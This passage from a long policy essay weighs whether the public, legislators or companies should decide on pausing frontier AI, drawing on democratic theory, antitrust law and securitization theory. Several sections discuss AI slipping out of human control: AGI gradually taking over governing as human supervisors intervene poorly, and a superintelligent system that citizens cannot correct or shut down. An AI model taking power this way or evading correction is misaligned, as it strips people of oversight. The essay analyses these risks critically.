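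| Superintelligence statement, October 2025 | A ban, though the statement names no legislature | Scientists and the public would have to agree before the ban ended |
| Amodei, June 2026 | Mandatory tests and a power to block models | Testers would judge the risks, and the government would act on the results |
| Amodei, September 2026 | Legal support for cooperation between companies | Companies would agree on standards and limits |
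| Amodei, November 2026 | Tests, a minimum wait and a power to stop training | Officials could extend the wait or block a model |
| Altman and Brockman, November 2026 | Nothing specific | Developers would agree on thresholds |
| Sanders and Casar, September 2026 | A permanent ban, a pause and a new department | Regulators would write the rules that end the pause |

Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI praises the November essay but doubts that Anthropic will push for its proposals. He says the company's lobbyists have promoted only one federal bill, an industry draft from October that would have overridden some state laws and let the government block a model only when catastrophe was imminent. As a test, he proposes that someone write the strong bill Amodei describes and that Anthropic say publicly whether it supports it. If legislators wrote that bill, they could change parts of it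 that the company liked.

### Does a pause create deliberation?

Will Fithian, a statistics professor at Berkeley, wants companies to stop training new frontier models immediately so that society can "deliberate broadly about how to proceed" (Common Dreams). A slowdown weakens the case for a shortcut. If it halves the monthly chance of harm in the first example of the opening inequality, p falls from 11% to about 6%. The shortcut then does better only if the loss from a lasting wrong decision would be less than about 0.39 L, down from 0.76 L.

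But a slowdown helps only if legislators use the time. If the danger depends on how capable the models are, a slowdown mostly delays it, and a Congress that does nothing for a year will face the same danger with no better laws. September 2026 is a discouraging example. OpenAI paused the training and evaluation of its most capable models in the same month that Mike Johnson refused an emergency session and sent the House home early. OpenAI used its pause for safety and security work, while Congress spent the following weeks campaigning.

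A legal pause could give legislators a stronger incentive to act than a voluntary one. When Congress cannot agree, companies carry on building, so those who dislike regulation gain from gridlock. Under Sanders and Casar's bill, gridlock would keep development stopped, so the companies would have a strong reason to help regulators finish their rules. People who want AI stopped altogether would then have a reason to delay. The pause would reduce the pressure to settle the matter by default, but it would not guarantee a better debate.

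Anyone who counts the lives that slower AI might save should also count the patients who might die waiting for cures. Amodei notes that his father died of a disease that researchers learned to cure a few years later, and he expects AI to help cure most major diseases within a decade.

The wait in Amodei's fourth principle would give people time to test a model, but it is much shorter than most legislative debates, and passing a major law would take many such waits in a row. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a company needs four months to build a better model with the help of the last one, and so produces three generations a year. Adding a full 90-day wait to each cycle would cut that to about 1.7, and a 14-day wait would cut it to about 2.7. In practice the effect would be smaller, because researchers could keep using the previous model while the new one waited.

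### Who chose the length of the company pauses?

Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version of the wait, less than a quarter of the shortest period that Amodei wants Congress to require. It also delayed pretraining (the first and largest stage of training) for its next frontier model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to better protect the model's weights and improve its alignment. Amodei said no security incident had caused the delay (InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026)).

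Anthropic chose both periods, and in January it will judge for itself whether it has made enough progress to start training. The Bulgarian report *Страх от загуба на контрол* points out that Anthropic released two new frontier models, Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2, in the same month it announced the delay. OpenAI likewise decided when to begin its September pause and what work to do during it.

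A company does not wrong the public by holding back its own product, since nobody needs permission not to train a model. So these pauses are not shortcuts in themselves. They become a problem when legislators treat them as a substitute for rules, because a company that started a pause alone can also end it alone. Amodei writes that Anthropic would stop if it concluded that nobody could build AI safely, which leaves that judgement with Anthropic. He welcomed the voluntary accord that AI companies signed at the White House in September, but he acknowledges the general problem, warning that a single company abandoning its promises could endanger the public.

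Outside evaluators would help because they could tell the public whether a company had done the work it promised, but they would not decide how long the company should wait. Under Amodei's proposed law, Congress would have voted for the minimum wait, and an agency could extend it. That would transfer real authority to the government, although the figure of 60 to 90 days came from Amodei, whose own company would have to obey the law.

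### Antitrust waivers

A company that slows down alone may lose customers to one that doesn't, so the heads of both companies want shared standards. But American antitrust law forbids competitors from making agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, and a joint promise to hold back better products could easily break that law. That is why Amodei calls some forms of coordination "legally challenging" and says they will need government support.

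Good intentions are a poor defence in antitrust cases. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), engineers had agreed not to compete on price before a client chose one of them, and argued that competitive bidding would lead to unsafe buildings. The Supreme Court rejected this defence, holding that the law had already settled whether competition was desirable. AI companies can still cooperate in many ways, such as exchanging warnings about cyberattacks. They would take the greatest legal risk by agreeing on how capable their next models may be or when to release them.

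The bills that House Democrats championed in September would have waived antitrust law so that companies could cooperate on safety. A waiver that Congress debates and passes does not bypass the public, but an agreement made under the waiver may. Suppose Congress allows "safety coordination" without defining it, and five companies then meet privately and agree not to release a certain kind of model for a year. Legislators would have approved the meeting without considering the decision, which would also affect hospitals, universities and smaller developers.

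The Defense Production Act already contains a more careful procedure. When conditions threaten the national defence, officials can sponsor a voluntary agreement between competitors, and the companies then have a defence against antitrust suits. The attorney general must first publish a finding that no agreement less harmful to competition would serve the purpose. In 2020 the Federal Emergency Management Agency used this procedure to let companies coordinate supplies of medical equipment during the pandemic. An AI waiver could copy it, adding a sunset clause and a requirement to publish the companies' agreement. But the executive would decide whether to sponsor an agreement, and President Trump opposes a slowdown.

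A direct legal limit would avoid most of the difficulty. If Congress required every frontier developer to wait 90 days, the companies could obey the law without having to agree on anything. Waivers are therefore most useful as a stopgap while Congress debates, which is also when the companies' private choices are hardest for the public to correct.

### Can one country slow down alone?

Some domestic competitors have not joined in. Outlook India reported after the September essay that Google DeepMind was not endorsing an industry slowdown. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a hostile account of the November essay, reports that Google released four frontier models between mid-October and 18 November. A federal law could bind Google as well as Anthropic, but it could not bind a developer in China.

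Amodei would use part of the American lead for caution and protect the rest. He wants Congress to block shipments of chips and chipmaking equipment to China, cut off remote access from China to data centres, and make it harder to steal model weights or copy models by distillation. Freedom Bunker reports that he estimates American laboratories are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. If each generation of models delayed them by a full 90 days, that lead would be gone after two to four generations, unless Chinese developers slowed down too or export controls held them back. The actual delay would be shorter, since older models could still help with research, but the calculation shows why he pairs the wait with export controls.

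The controls make the third step of his September plan harder. The Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, called the plan an attempt "to curb China's AI development through technological barriers", according to Alberto in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. Chinese officials may well ask why they should sign a safety agreement with a country that is trying to keep them behind. Trump rejected the plan, saying that a slowdown would endanger the American lead.

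Fithian wants the United States to negotiate an international halt immediately. This would remove the problem of a shrinking lead, but only if each country could check that the other had stopped. Katzke and Futerman's hope for mutual restraint has the same weakness. The objection about a shrinking lead applies most strongly to a unilateral ban like the one Sanders and Casar propose, because American developers would permanently give up superintelligence while foreign ones remained free to build it. Supporters of the ban can reply that a superintelligence nobody can control would endanger China as much as the United States, so Chinese leaders have their own reasons to stop. The two governments have at least agreed on a hotline for reporting AI incidents, though it commits neither of them to slow down.

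## Why democratic theorists reject the shortcut

People who want to slow AI down assume that the public, rather than a company or a president, should decide how it develops. Philosophers defend this assumption in two ways. Some argue that people have a right to take part in decisions that bind them, so a shortcut wrongs them even if it turns out well. Others argue that shortcuts tend to turn out badly, because a small group misses things that a larger public would notice. Evidence that ordinary voters know little about AI weakens the argument about mistakes much more than the argument about rights.

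### Lafont on blind deference

Cristina Lafont, a political philosopher at Northwestern University, argues from rights in *Democracy without Shortcuts* (2020). Because the state forces people to obey its laws, she thinks they must be able to see themselves as the laws' authors, and that whoever imposes a law owes them reasons they can reasonably accept. She therefore rejects any system that expects citizens to defer blindly to the decisions of a majority, a panel of experts or a group of citizens picked by lottery.

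In *Against Anti-Democratic Shortcuts* (2020), a reply to her critics, she explains that a citizen who knows nothing about a technical question can sensibly defer to someone who shares her interests, values and aims. Her deference is blind only if she has no reason to expect the decision to match the one she would make with the relevant information. A voter who picks a candidate by tossing a coin defers blindly. So does a citizen who accepts a group's verdict only because the group is likely to be correct, since a correct decision might still conflict with her values.

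Decisions about AI involve values as well as facts. In *A militant defence of democracy* (2020), Lafont discusses the pandemic, when doctors and economists could explain the choices but had no right to make them. Citizens had to decide which economic risks to take to save lives, and how much danger to ask first responders to accept. Similarly, people who test AI models may be able to estimate the chance that a model will help someone rob a bank, but they are not trained to judge how large a chance is worth accepting for the model's benefits.

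Defenders of shortcuts usually promise that the public can take the power back. Lafont rejects this answer, pointing out that citizens who let a dictator decide everything do not live in a democracy just because they can later change their minds. On her view, bypassing the public is still wrong even if a sunset clause limits how long it lasts.

She also doubts that the shortcut saves much time. In *Sticking to the Long Road of Participatory Democracy*, she warns citizens against believing they can get "better outcomes faster by leaving their fellow citizens behind". People who disagree with a policy have to change their minds before they will support it, and nobody can do that for them. A limit on AI model training, for example, would have to survive several elections, and voters who never heard the reasons for it could easily elect someone who promised to scrap it.

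Linares (2023), in *Democracia sin atajos*, objects that Lafont asks too much of ordinary citizens and overlooks the benefits of deferring to people who know more. Few people could follow the argument over Fable 5's safeguards, for example. Lafont's narrow definition partly answers this, because citizens need only a reason to think that the officials share their priorities. But that makes her objection to a president weaker than it first appears. Someone who voted for Trump because he promised to be tough on China had some reason to expect to agree with the order against Fable 5. Her objection is strongest on behalf of everyone else, who had no such reason. The government still owed them an explanation, which the commerce secretary's letter did not give.

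### "What makes you boss?"

In *Democratic Authority*, the philosopher David Estlund (2008) accepts that some people know better than others what the state should do, but denies that this gives them a right to rule. He calls that inference the expert/boss fallacy, and replies to it: "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?" A doctor is allowed to operate mainly because the patient has agreed, and most people have never agreed to obey their government, let alone a panel of AI experts.

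Some other premise must connect expertise to the authority to rule. In *Expert/Boss Fallacy* (2006), part of a Cato Unbound debate with the economist Bryan Caplan, Estlund tries the premise that whoever actually knows best may make and enforce the laws. This implies that Catholics may rule everyone else if Catholicism is true. Hardly any non-Catholic would accept that, and substituting economists for Catholics does not improve the argument. Estlund proposes instead that a claim to expertise justifies authority only if it is acceptable to every "qualified" point of view, which excludes crazy and vicious views but includes many mistaken ones.

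This test is hard to pass for anyone who wants to decide about AI on behalf of others. Many reasonable people, including many AI researchers, disagree with Yudkowsky about the danger, so on Estlund's view neither he nor anyone he chose would be entitled to overrule them, even if he is right.

Choosing the experts by a neutral standard, such as education, does not solve the problem. John Stuart Mill wanted to give educated people extra votes, and Estlund agrees that education helps people govern wisely. But the educated might also share a bias that does more harm than their education does good. Even if officials balanced the group by race, class and sex, someone could still reasonably suspect a bias that nobody can measure. The same suspicion would apply to a panel of AI researchers. Many of them work for companies that profit from AI, or chose the field because they were excited about it,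 and including members from every laboratory would not remove that doubt.

In Cato Unbound's *The Circularity of General Acceptability?* (2006), Caplan wrote that "because I know best" seems a much better answer to Estlund's question than "because there are more of us", and that Estlund's test comes close to assuming that democracy is right. Estlund answers that voting must pass the test too, and that fairness alone isn't enough to pass it. If it were, a government could flip coins, which is just as fair and much cheaper. He thinks democracy has authority partly because it tends to decide better than chance, in a way that no one with a qualified view can deny. So he relies on a modest claim about good decisions as well as on rights. In *Reply to Copp, Gaus, Richardson, and Edmundson* (2011), he admitted that he had done little to defend the claim that democracies tend to decide well.

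Two other arguments against rule by experts don't rely on Estlund's test, and both fit AI closely. *Authority and Expertise* accepts that political experts exist, but argues that their authority is justified only as a remedy for other people's unreliability. The remedy fails if the people who obey still face much the same problem. Citizens who cannot judge whether a model is dangerous would have to judge which experts to obey, and experts can disagree, as Amazon's researchers and Anthropic's staff did about the same jailbreak in June 2026. Peter, in *Political Authority and Expertise*, adds that political decisions often concern complex issues on which nobody has sufficiently robust expertise. Peter's point is the best argument for keeping experts in an advisory role while a technology is new. It would lose some force if researchers developed tests that reliably predicted which models cause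 harm.

### Condorcet's jury theorem

The argument about mistakes has an older, more mathematical history. In 1785 the Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician, considered a group voting between two options, one of which is right. Suppose each member has the same probability r of being right, and their votes are independent, meaning that one member being right doesn't change the chance that another is. If r is above one half, a majority is more likely to be right than any single member, and its chance of being right approaches certainty as the group grows.

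If five experts are each independently right 70% of the time, their majority is right about 84% of the time. This is the sum of the chances that exactly three are right (10 × 0.7³ × 0.3², or about 31%), that exactly four are right (about 36%), and that all five are right (about 17%). By the same method, a majority of 101 people who are each right only 55% of the time is also right about 84% of the time, so a much larger group of less reliable people does as well as the experts.

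Independence matters a great deal. In the last column below, everyone in the group follows a single source, such as a news report or a standard test, half the time and judges independently the rest of the time. The source is right as often as each member is.

| Group | Each member is right | Majority right, independent votes | Majority right, shared source half the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 experts | 70% | 84% | 77% |
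| 101 people | 55% | 84% | 70% |
| 1,001 people | 55% | 99.9% | 77% |
| 101 people | 45% | 16% | 30% |
| 5 experts | 45% | 41% | 43% |

A large group magnifies whatever tendency its members have. If they are slightly worse than a coin flip, a majority of 101 is right only 16% of the time, while a majority of five experts with the same weakness is right 41% of the time. Sharing a source hurts the crowd more than the experts, because the crowd's advantage comes from its size. If everyone always followed one source, the crowd would be right 55% of the time and the experts 70%, regardless of group size. Experts lose by this too, since five evaluators who all rely on the same flawed test of a model are about as useful as one.

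If the crowd and the experts are equally reliable, the inequality in the opening section favours whichever of them is faster. That may be the crowd, because the theorem concerns voting, which is quick. A polling company could question 1,001 people in an evening. But informing them well enough to do better than chance takes much longer. On 12 June only a few people in Washington and at Anthropic and Amazon knew about the jailbreak, so people polled that night would have been guessing.

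Estlund doubts that we can simply assume voters do better than chance. Voters often share prejudices and factual errors. He notes that Democrats and Republicans in Congress vote against each other so regularly that the two parties cannot both be better than random on the questions that divide them.

He also points out that "chance" depends on the wording of the question. If officials ask whether to restrict a model, there are two answers, and a guess is right half the time. But "restrict" might mean withdrawing the model, limiting it to trusted users, or requiring foreigners to have a licence. If officials list these separately, alongside not restricting the model, there are four options and a guess is right a quarter of the time. A voter who is right half the time does no better than chance with the first wording but well with the second, although the decision is the same.

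With more than two options, even large groups may choose badly. Estlund gives the example of voters who have a 34% chance of choosing the best of three options and a 33% chance of choosing each of the others. The best option wins 40.7% of the time with 301 voters and 48.9% with 1,001. It wins more often than either rival, but one of the two wrong options still wins more than half the time.

He therefore puts his hope in discussion instead of voting. Several blind men each touch a different part of an elephant. If they vote on whether it is an elephant, each will probably say no, and the majority will be wrong. If they tell one another what they feel, they will probably work out what it is.

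### Diversity and the Hong–Page theorem

Hélène Landemore, a political theorist at Yale, bases a full defence of democracy on this kind of conversation. In *Democratic Reason* (2013) she argues that a group's cognitive diversity, the variety in how its members see and approach problems, often matters more than their individual ability. Nobody knows in advance what problems a country will face or who will have the useful idea, so she thinks the safest policy is to include everyone. This argument applies well to a new technology, because nobody yet knows which kinds of knowledge will matter.

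Landemore relies partly on a theorem that Lu Hong and Scott Page published in 2004. In their model, a problem is a set of possible solutions, each with a value. A solver starts at one solution, moves to better ones, and eventually gets stuck. Team members take turns, each continuing from where another got stuck. Hong and Page assume that no solver always finds the best solution alone, that every inferior solution can be improved by some type of solver, and that the solvers come from a very large pool. They prove that, under these assumptions, a random team of a suitable size will beat an equally large team of the best individual solvers.

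An invented example shows why a large random team can outperform a team of the best individuals. Suppose four solutions are worth 1, 2, 3 and 4 points, and a solver is equally likely to start at any of them. Ann's type goes straight from 1 or 2 to 4 but gets stuck at 3, so it scores 3.75 on average. Bob's type gets stuck at 1 and 2 but can go from 3 to 4, so it averages 2.75. Two solvers of Ann's type get stuck in the same place, so together they still average 3.75, but Ann and Bob together always reach 4. In a very large pool, the best individuals are all of one type, so the expert team has only Anns, while a large random team has every type.

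Abigail Thompson, a mathematician at the University of California, Davis, argued in the *Notices of the American Mathematical Society* in 2014 that Hong and Page's theorem is trivial once the technical language is removed. Its assumptions guarantee that the random team always has a member who can make progress when the others are stuck, and that the expert team's members are identical. The theorem then amounts to little more than the claim that a team which always finds the best answer beats a team which sometimes doesn't. Thompson also rejected Hong and Page's computer simulations as support for their claims about real groups.

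Thompson is right that the mathematics doesn't show that diverse groups beat experts in practice. It describes one way they could, and only evidence can show how often that happens. A separate problem is that the mathematics assumes everyone agrees on what each solution is worth, and in politics people don't. A security official and a hospital that uses Fable 5 may disagree over whether a shutdown improves matters at all, and then the team can't agree on what counts as progress.

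Even so, the June order is a good example of a small group all missing the same problem. A few outsiders might have pointed out within an hour that the order shut out allied cyber defenders. But that supports adding a few well-chosen outsiders, which is much less than consulting the whole public.

Lafont makes the same objection to Landemore. If citizens matter because their knowledge varies, a representative sample has nearly all of that variety, and no one else is needed. Lafont thinks people have a right to take part because the law will coerce them, whether or not they know anything useful. Landemore is less troubled by samples, and in *Open Democracy* (2020) she defends giving real power to assemblies chosen by lottery. Her argument therefore rules out a decision by a dozen like-minded insiders but allows one by a small, varied body that works quickly.

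### Anderson on laws as experiments

Elizabeth Anderson, a philosopher at the University of Michigan, considered both theorems in "The Epistemology of Democracy" (2006) and preferred a third account, from the American philosopher John Dewey. Dewey treated a law as an experiment in which citizens discuss a problem, adopt a solution, see how it works, and change it if it fails. Elections, a free press, petitions and protests are valuable because governments can learn from them what went wrong. One of Anderson's examples is community forestry in South Asia, where groups run largely by men made rules about forests from which women gathered much of the firewood and fodder. The rules were worse because the groups did not hear from the women, who knew most about using the forest.

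On this account, speed matters less than whether mistakes come to light. The order against Fable 5 got some feedback, from Anthropic's published tests and from members of Congress. A shortcut that officials kept secret, or that made criticism dangerous, would get no such feedback.

Anderson's account helps least with irreversible harm, because nobody can learn from an experiment that kills everyone. The urgency argument is strongest in those cases. But a pivotal act would be irreversible too, and if the group made a mistake, nobody could correct it. Dewey's method also includes discussion before the experiment, when citizens can imagine how a plan might fail. If an error would be permanent, that discussion is the only part of the method left, so skipping it is a greater loss.

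### The case for rule by the knowledgeable

Jason Brennan, a philosopher at Georgetown University, thinks theorists like these judge voters too generously. In *Against Democracy* (2016) he compares voters to jurors. If a jury convicted someone without listening to the evidence, or because the jurors disliked him, nobody should make him accept the verdict. Brennan argues that citizens have a similar right not to be subjected to incompetent political decisions. Most voters know little about politics, and one vote is so unlikely to change a result that they have little reason to learn more. He could say their ignorance is worse on AI, where even the basic facts change within months.

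Brennan avoids the expert/boss fallacy. He agrees that knowledge gives nobody a right to rule, but argues that incompetence can disqualify people from ruling others. *Estlund on Epistocracy* also argues that Estlund's reasoning does not block every form of rule by the knowledgeable. These arguments seriously challenge the view that asking experts "what makes you boss?" ends the debate, because experts can ask voters the same question.

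But Brennan's argument does little to support the case for urgency. He suggests, for example, giving extra votes to people who pass a test, or creating a council of knowledgeable people that could veto laws but not make them. Neither is faster than ordinary politics, and a veto would add a step. His fastest proposal is a "simulated oracle", which uses surveys to estimate what the public would want if it were well informed. It resembles the AI agents proposed in *Full-Stack Alignment*, which would extrapolate what citizens would approve. Lafont would object that no actual citizen has thought the matter through.

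Brennan's standard of competence also applies to the people who bypass public deliberation. It is not clear that officials decided competently when they stopped a model without visibly consulting the government's own testers. If experts disagree because the evidence is poor, perhaps neither they nor the voters are competent to make a drastic decision, which is a reason to prefer cautious and reversible ones.

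In "Against 'Democratizing AI'" (2023), Johannes Himmelreich, a philosopher at Syracuse University, opposes the idea that more people should take part in more decisions about how developers design and use AI. He argues that such decisions usually don't need the kind of public authorisation that laws do, and that existing institutions already govern them. He adds that participation takes time and money, which disadvantages people who have little of either, and that those who do take part may neglect minorities or make moral mistakes. He also doubts that participation is the right remedy for the injustices that lead people to demand it.

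A deadline strengthens the objection about time and money, since a public consultation on every new model would be hopeless when companies release several a month. But Himmelreich's alternative is to make government agencies and the executive more democratic. His claim that extra participation is redundant depends on legislatures and agencies already doing their work, so it doesn't support bypassing the legislature as well.

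### Who should choose AGI?

Himmelreich's claim that AI development needs no special authorisation is hardest to defend for AGI. In *AGI and Democracy* (2024), the philosopher Seth Lazar and Alex Pascal, who worked on AI policy in the Biden White House, argue that public debate has focused only on guardrails for AI, which they consider necessary, and neglected whether to build AGI at all. A few people at a few companies are making that choice for everyone, which Lazar and Pascal call self-evidently undemocratic. They want the public to decide whether to give AGI a "greenlight".

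These theorists reject the idea that AGI is inevitable, noting that countries have held back human cloning. The comparison is not very reassuring, because a cloned human would bring no military advantage and little profit. Advocates of racing to build AGI can reply that a country that refuses to approve it may only be choosing to let a rival build it first. But the public can weigh that risk when it decides, so the reply doesn't show that the public should have no choice.

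Lazar and Pascal also distinguish democratic inputs from democratic control. A company that asks the public for advice still decides which questions to ask and what to do with the answers, and once investors have put in tens of billions of dollars, their interests determine its priorities. By this standard, Altman and Brockman's statement that society must set the final limit on superintelligence gives the public no control.

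Their most original worry is that the urgency argument would also justify handing decisions to AGI, not just to human experts. If AGI is better than people at governing, and new threats arise faster than people can deal with them, the temptation to let AGI decide for everyone will be strong. They argue that human supervisors would offer little protection, because research on automation shows that people who step in only at critical moments do so badly. AGI could end up governing without any AI system rebelling, through a series of steps that each looked reasonable to hurried officials.

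Rost (2026), in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, imagines people taking that last step and giving a superintelligent system limited governing powers. He assesses the system on six requirements, including accountability, legitimacy and whether people can correct or shut it down, and finds that it fails four. Rost thinks better institutions could fix two of the failures by limiting the system's powers and making the arrangement more resilient, but he sees no such remedy for the other two. Citizens could not follow the system's reasons or effectively challenge something permanently more capable than they were. A legislature can delegate to a central bank because it can monitor the bank and take the power back, and both abilities would weaken if the delegate understood the legislators far better than they understood it.

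Good performance does not guarantee acceptance, either. In *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (2026), Abiri argues that AI systems already govern people when they rank posts or filter job applicants. Social media companies gave billions of people new ways to speak, and the public still asked why a handful of firms should set the rules. Abiri uses "legitimacy" in the sociological sense, meaning that the governed believe power is rightful, so his evidence cannot prove Lafont's moral claim. But it suggests that a technically sound shortcut could fail because people resist it.

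In his more recent work, Lazar is less confident about the institutions he wants to protect. In *Navigating the AGI Reckoning*, he describes liberal democracies as sliding into several crises that reinforce one another. He thinks AI might lead to worldwide authoritarianism, but also that it might be the best hope of escape. If democratic institutions are failing anyway, people have less reason to wait for them and more reason to repair them.

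### Do these theorists allow an emergency exception?

Estlund argues that an emergency can give one person authority over others without their consent, at least in small groups. He imagines a flight attendant who, after a crash, tells a passenger called Joe to do as she says so that she can help the injured. Joe would be wrong to refuse, and Estlund argues that this puts him under her authority just as if he had agreed. He calls this normative consent. If she sends Joe for bandages when he correctly thinks they should secure fresh water first, he should still fetch the bandages, though she would lose her authority if she made a grave mistake.

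A government could use Estlund's flight attendant example to defend the June order, since officials who acted on a frightening report may deserve obedience even if they made a modest mistake. But in the example, everyone can see that the plane has crashed, and nobody reasonably doubts that the flight attendant has the training and position to lead. With AI, people disagree about whether there is an emergency, and several people claim to be the one who should lead. The example would fit better if a swarm of agents like the one that attacked Hugging Face were spreading through hospital computers and a public cybersecurity agency ordered companies to disconnect them.

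Some philosophers think even this exception is a mistake. *Normative Consent and Epistemic Conceptions of Democratic Authority* argues that Estlund's reasoning would bind citizens to whichever procedure best solves the moral problem, which may not be democratic. Some citizens could then reasonably reject the procedure, so it would fail his own test. Maring (2017), in *Occam's Razor and Non-Voluntarist Accounts of Political Authority*, considers someone who seizes control in a dire emergency and gives the right orders. The others should follow her orders because the orders are right, but Maring rejects theories that give her authority over people who did nothing to grant it. The difference matters when an order is wrong. If orders bind people only because they are right, a company has no duty to withdraw a harmless AI model merely because an official told it to.

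Lafont's pandemic example shows that she keeps her principle in a crisis, but the principle allows faster action than it seems to. She accepts that experts may set interest rates if the public has already chosen the goals, such as low inflation and low unemployment. By the same reasoning, an agency could halt a dangerous model within an hour if legislators had already debated and enacted the grounds for doing so. She also insists on an effective right to challenge laws in court. American export law largely lacks this safeguard because it allows judicial review only on narrow grounds. Abiri's proposal for a quick and impartial "second look", with published deadlines and real remedies, would supply something close to it.

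The philosopher Joseph Raz's theory of authority is the most favorable to an emergency body. On his view, an authority is legitimate if following its orders helps people do what they already have good reason to do. Rost explains that citizens need not understand the authority's reasoning, but they must be able to judge its record. A body that has never handled an AI emergency has no record to judge. It could start building one by handling smaller incidents in public and letting outsiders examine its mistakes before it faces a larger emergency.

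## Critics who see the emergency as a political construction

Democratic theorists mostly ask who may act in an emergency, but another group of critics asks how people come to believe that there is one. These critics study the speeches, reports and open letters that describe AI as a threat to survival, and argue that governments and companies gain powers through such language that they would not otherwise get.

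### How an issue becomes a matter of security

Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and Jaap de Wilde set out the theory behind this criticism, securitization theory, in *Security: A New Framework for Analysis* (1998). They drew on the philosopher J. L. Austin's observation that people sometimes change the world just by speaking, as a couple do when they say "I do" at a wedding. Calling something a security issue can work in the same way, because it asks listeners to apply different rules to it. Critical Legal Thinking's *Key Concept* (2025) describes the parts of the process, which run in this order:

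1. Someone with authority speaks, usually a minister, a general or another member of an elite.
2. The speaker names something with a legitimate claim to survive, such as a state, an economy or a species. Scholars call this the referent object.
3. The speaker claims that it faces an existential threat and that the response cannot wait.
4. An audience accepts the claim. Depending on the issue, the audience may be voters, legislators or military leaders.
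5. The speaker can then use extraordinary measures that the normal rules would not allow.

If the audience rejects the claim of emergency, the speaker has made only a "securitizing move", and ordinary politics continues. The size of the danger does not determine whether the audience accepts the claim. Road accidents kill far more people each year than terrorists do, yet governments have used terrorism, not road accidents, to justify mass surveillance and war.

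The theory shares Schmitt's interest in who declares the exception, but it treats the public as an audience that can decline to be persuaded, whereas Schmitt's sovereign does not need the public's agreement.

In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety published a well-known one-sentence warning, signed by hundreds of researchers and several heads of AI companies, that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war.

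| | Extinction statement, 2023 | Aschenbrenner, 2024 | Sanders, December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speaker | Researchers and company heads | A former OpenAI researcher | A senator |
| Thing to protect | Humanity | The United States and the "free world" | Humanity |
| Threat | AI | Mainly China with superintelligence | AI |
| Audience | Governments and the public | Mainly officials in Washington | Congress and voters |
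| Measures | None named | A secret government project | A ban, a pause and a new department |
| Who would authorise them | Not stated | Officials, with money from Congress | Congress, by an ordinary vote |

Sanders wanted an ordinary law, so under the strict definition he would not have securitized AI even if he had persuaded everyone. A critic who notices only his alarming language will group him with people who want to bypass Congress.

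The June order against Fable 5 is harder to fit into the theory, because Commerce Secretary Lutnick already had the power under a 2018 statute and did not have to persuade an audience. Buzan, Wæver and de Wilde allowed for such cases. When a threat keeps returning, they wrote, a society builds permanent institutions to deal with it, and officials no longer have to argue for urgency each time. In the Netherlands, they noted, it is enough to say "dikes". If AI follows this pattern, the public's best chance to refuse comes when legislators write the statute, possibly years before anyone uses it.

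Wæver generally wanted to move issues back into ordinary politics, which he called desecuritization. Some critics think this is wrong for a problem as grave as climate change, where emergency language might finally produce enough money and effort. Lene Hansen, who works in the same tradition, objects that the theory concentrates on what powerful people say, so it can overlook people in danger who cannot speak safely or whom nobody would listen to.

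### Protecting a nation or protecting humanity

Buzan and Wæver later used the term macrosecuritization for claims about something larger than a state, such as a civilisation or the whole of humanity. In a 2023 doctoral thesis at the University of Toronto, the political scientist Nathan Sears compared ten attempts to get the great powers to treat a danger as a threat to all of humanity. The cases included the control of atomic energy in the 1940s, biological weapons, the ozone hole, global warming and AI. The efforts on biological weapons and the ozone hole were among those that partly succeeded. He found that in the failed attempts, governments cared more about national survival than about the survival of humanity.

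The classic example is the Baruch Plan of 1946, in which the United States offered to put atomic energy under international control. The Soviet Union would not give up building a bomb while the Americans still had theirs. Both governments saw the danger to the world, but each thought falling behind was more dangerous.

Sears's comparison shows that national framing and failure to cooperate go together, but the framing may not be the cause. The atomic bomb promised an enormous military advantage, while the chemicals that damaged the ozone layer offered none, and manufacturers found substitutes for them. Perhaps the prospect of such an advantage makes governments both talk about national survival and refuse to cooperate. In that case, better language about AI would achieve little, because AI looks much more like the bomb than like the ozone hole.

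Framing a threat in national terms can also help everyone. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells (2025), in *The Securitization of Artificial Intelligence*, point out that the United States gave up its biological weapons programme to keep such weapons from spreading to its adversaries, and that states then negotiated a global ban. Similarly, a law that made AI companies guard their model weights against Chinese spies would also keep the weights from terrorists.

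Gideon Futerman, who co-wrote *The Manhattan Trap*, applied Sears's finding to Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness* in 2024. He counted 31 uses of "national security" in the series and six of "humanity". Of its seven uses of "existential", three concerned the race with China, and only one clearly referred to a danger AI itself posed to humanity. Futerman concluded that the series was helping to create the race it claimed to predict.

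He also doubted Aschenbrenner's promise that a country with a comfortable lead could pause for safety. Officials who believe that national survival depends on being ahead tend to keep feeling behind, even when they are ahead. The United States continued the Manhattan Project after Germany's bomb project had failed, and in the late 1950s many Americans feared a "missile gap" with the Soviet Union that did not exist. This is a better objection than the word counts, which measure what Aschenbrenner emphasised but not whether he was wrong about China.

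It is also hard to know how much difference Aschenbrenner made. American officials wrote about an AI contest with China years before 2024, and Futerman himself noted that The Economist had discussed Aschenbrenner's series without naming him. Futerman expected the cost of building AGI to delay it if there were no national security drive. Yet companies have kept producing much stronger models without the government project that Aschenbrenner forecast.

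Futerman does not want to return AI entirely to ordinary politics. He would prefer governments to treat it as a threat to humanity, because that leaves room for a moratorium or a shared international project. But governments can bypass the public as easily when they invoke a threat to humanity as when they invoke a threat to the nation.

In *Existential security*, Hobson and Corry (2023) respond to an essay in which Sears proposed a security policy for the survival of the whole species. They ask who would define humanity and speak for it, since people have often used the word in ways that excluded others. There is also no world government whose voters could reject a claim made on their behalf. Powerful states could present their own interests as everyone's, and the result might be rule by "a global security elite".

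Their other concern is that an emergency can last forever if governments may use emergency measures against risks as well as threats. A threat is close and specific, so people can tell when it has passed, whereas a risk is a possibility of future harm that may never disappear. Hobson and Corry cite Bostrom's vulnerable world as the most dramatic example of treating risks as emergencies, although they present him as a firmer advocate of surveillance than he is. Their essay is short and conceptual, and like the warnings they criticise, it describes a possible future. They offer no case in which a global elite gained power this way.

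### What the discourse studies measured

Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells, of the Observatory of Global Catastrophic Risks, looked for these patterns in 25 American texts. The texts were government documents, statements by scientists and other experts, and articles from CNN and The New York Times. They labelled passages with 30 codes, such as "militarization" and "regulation", then counted how often each code appeared and noted which ones appeared together.

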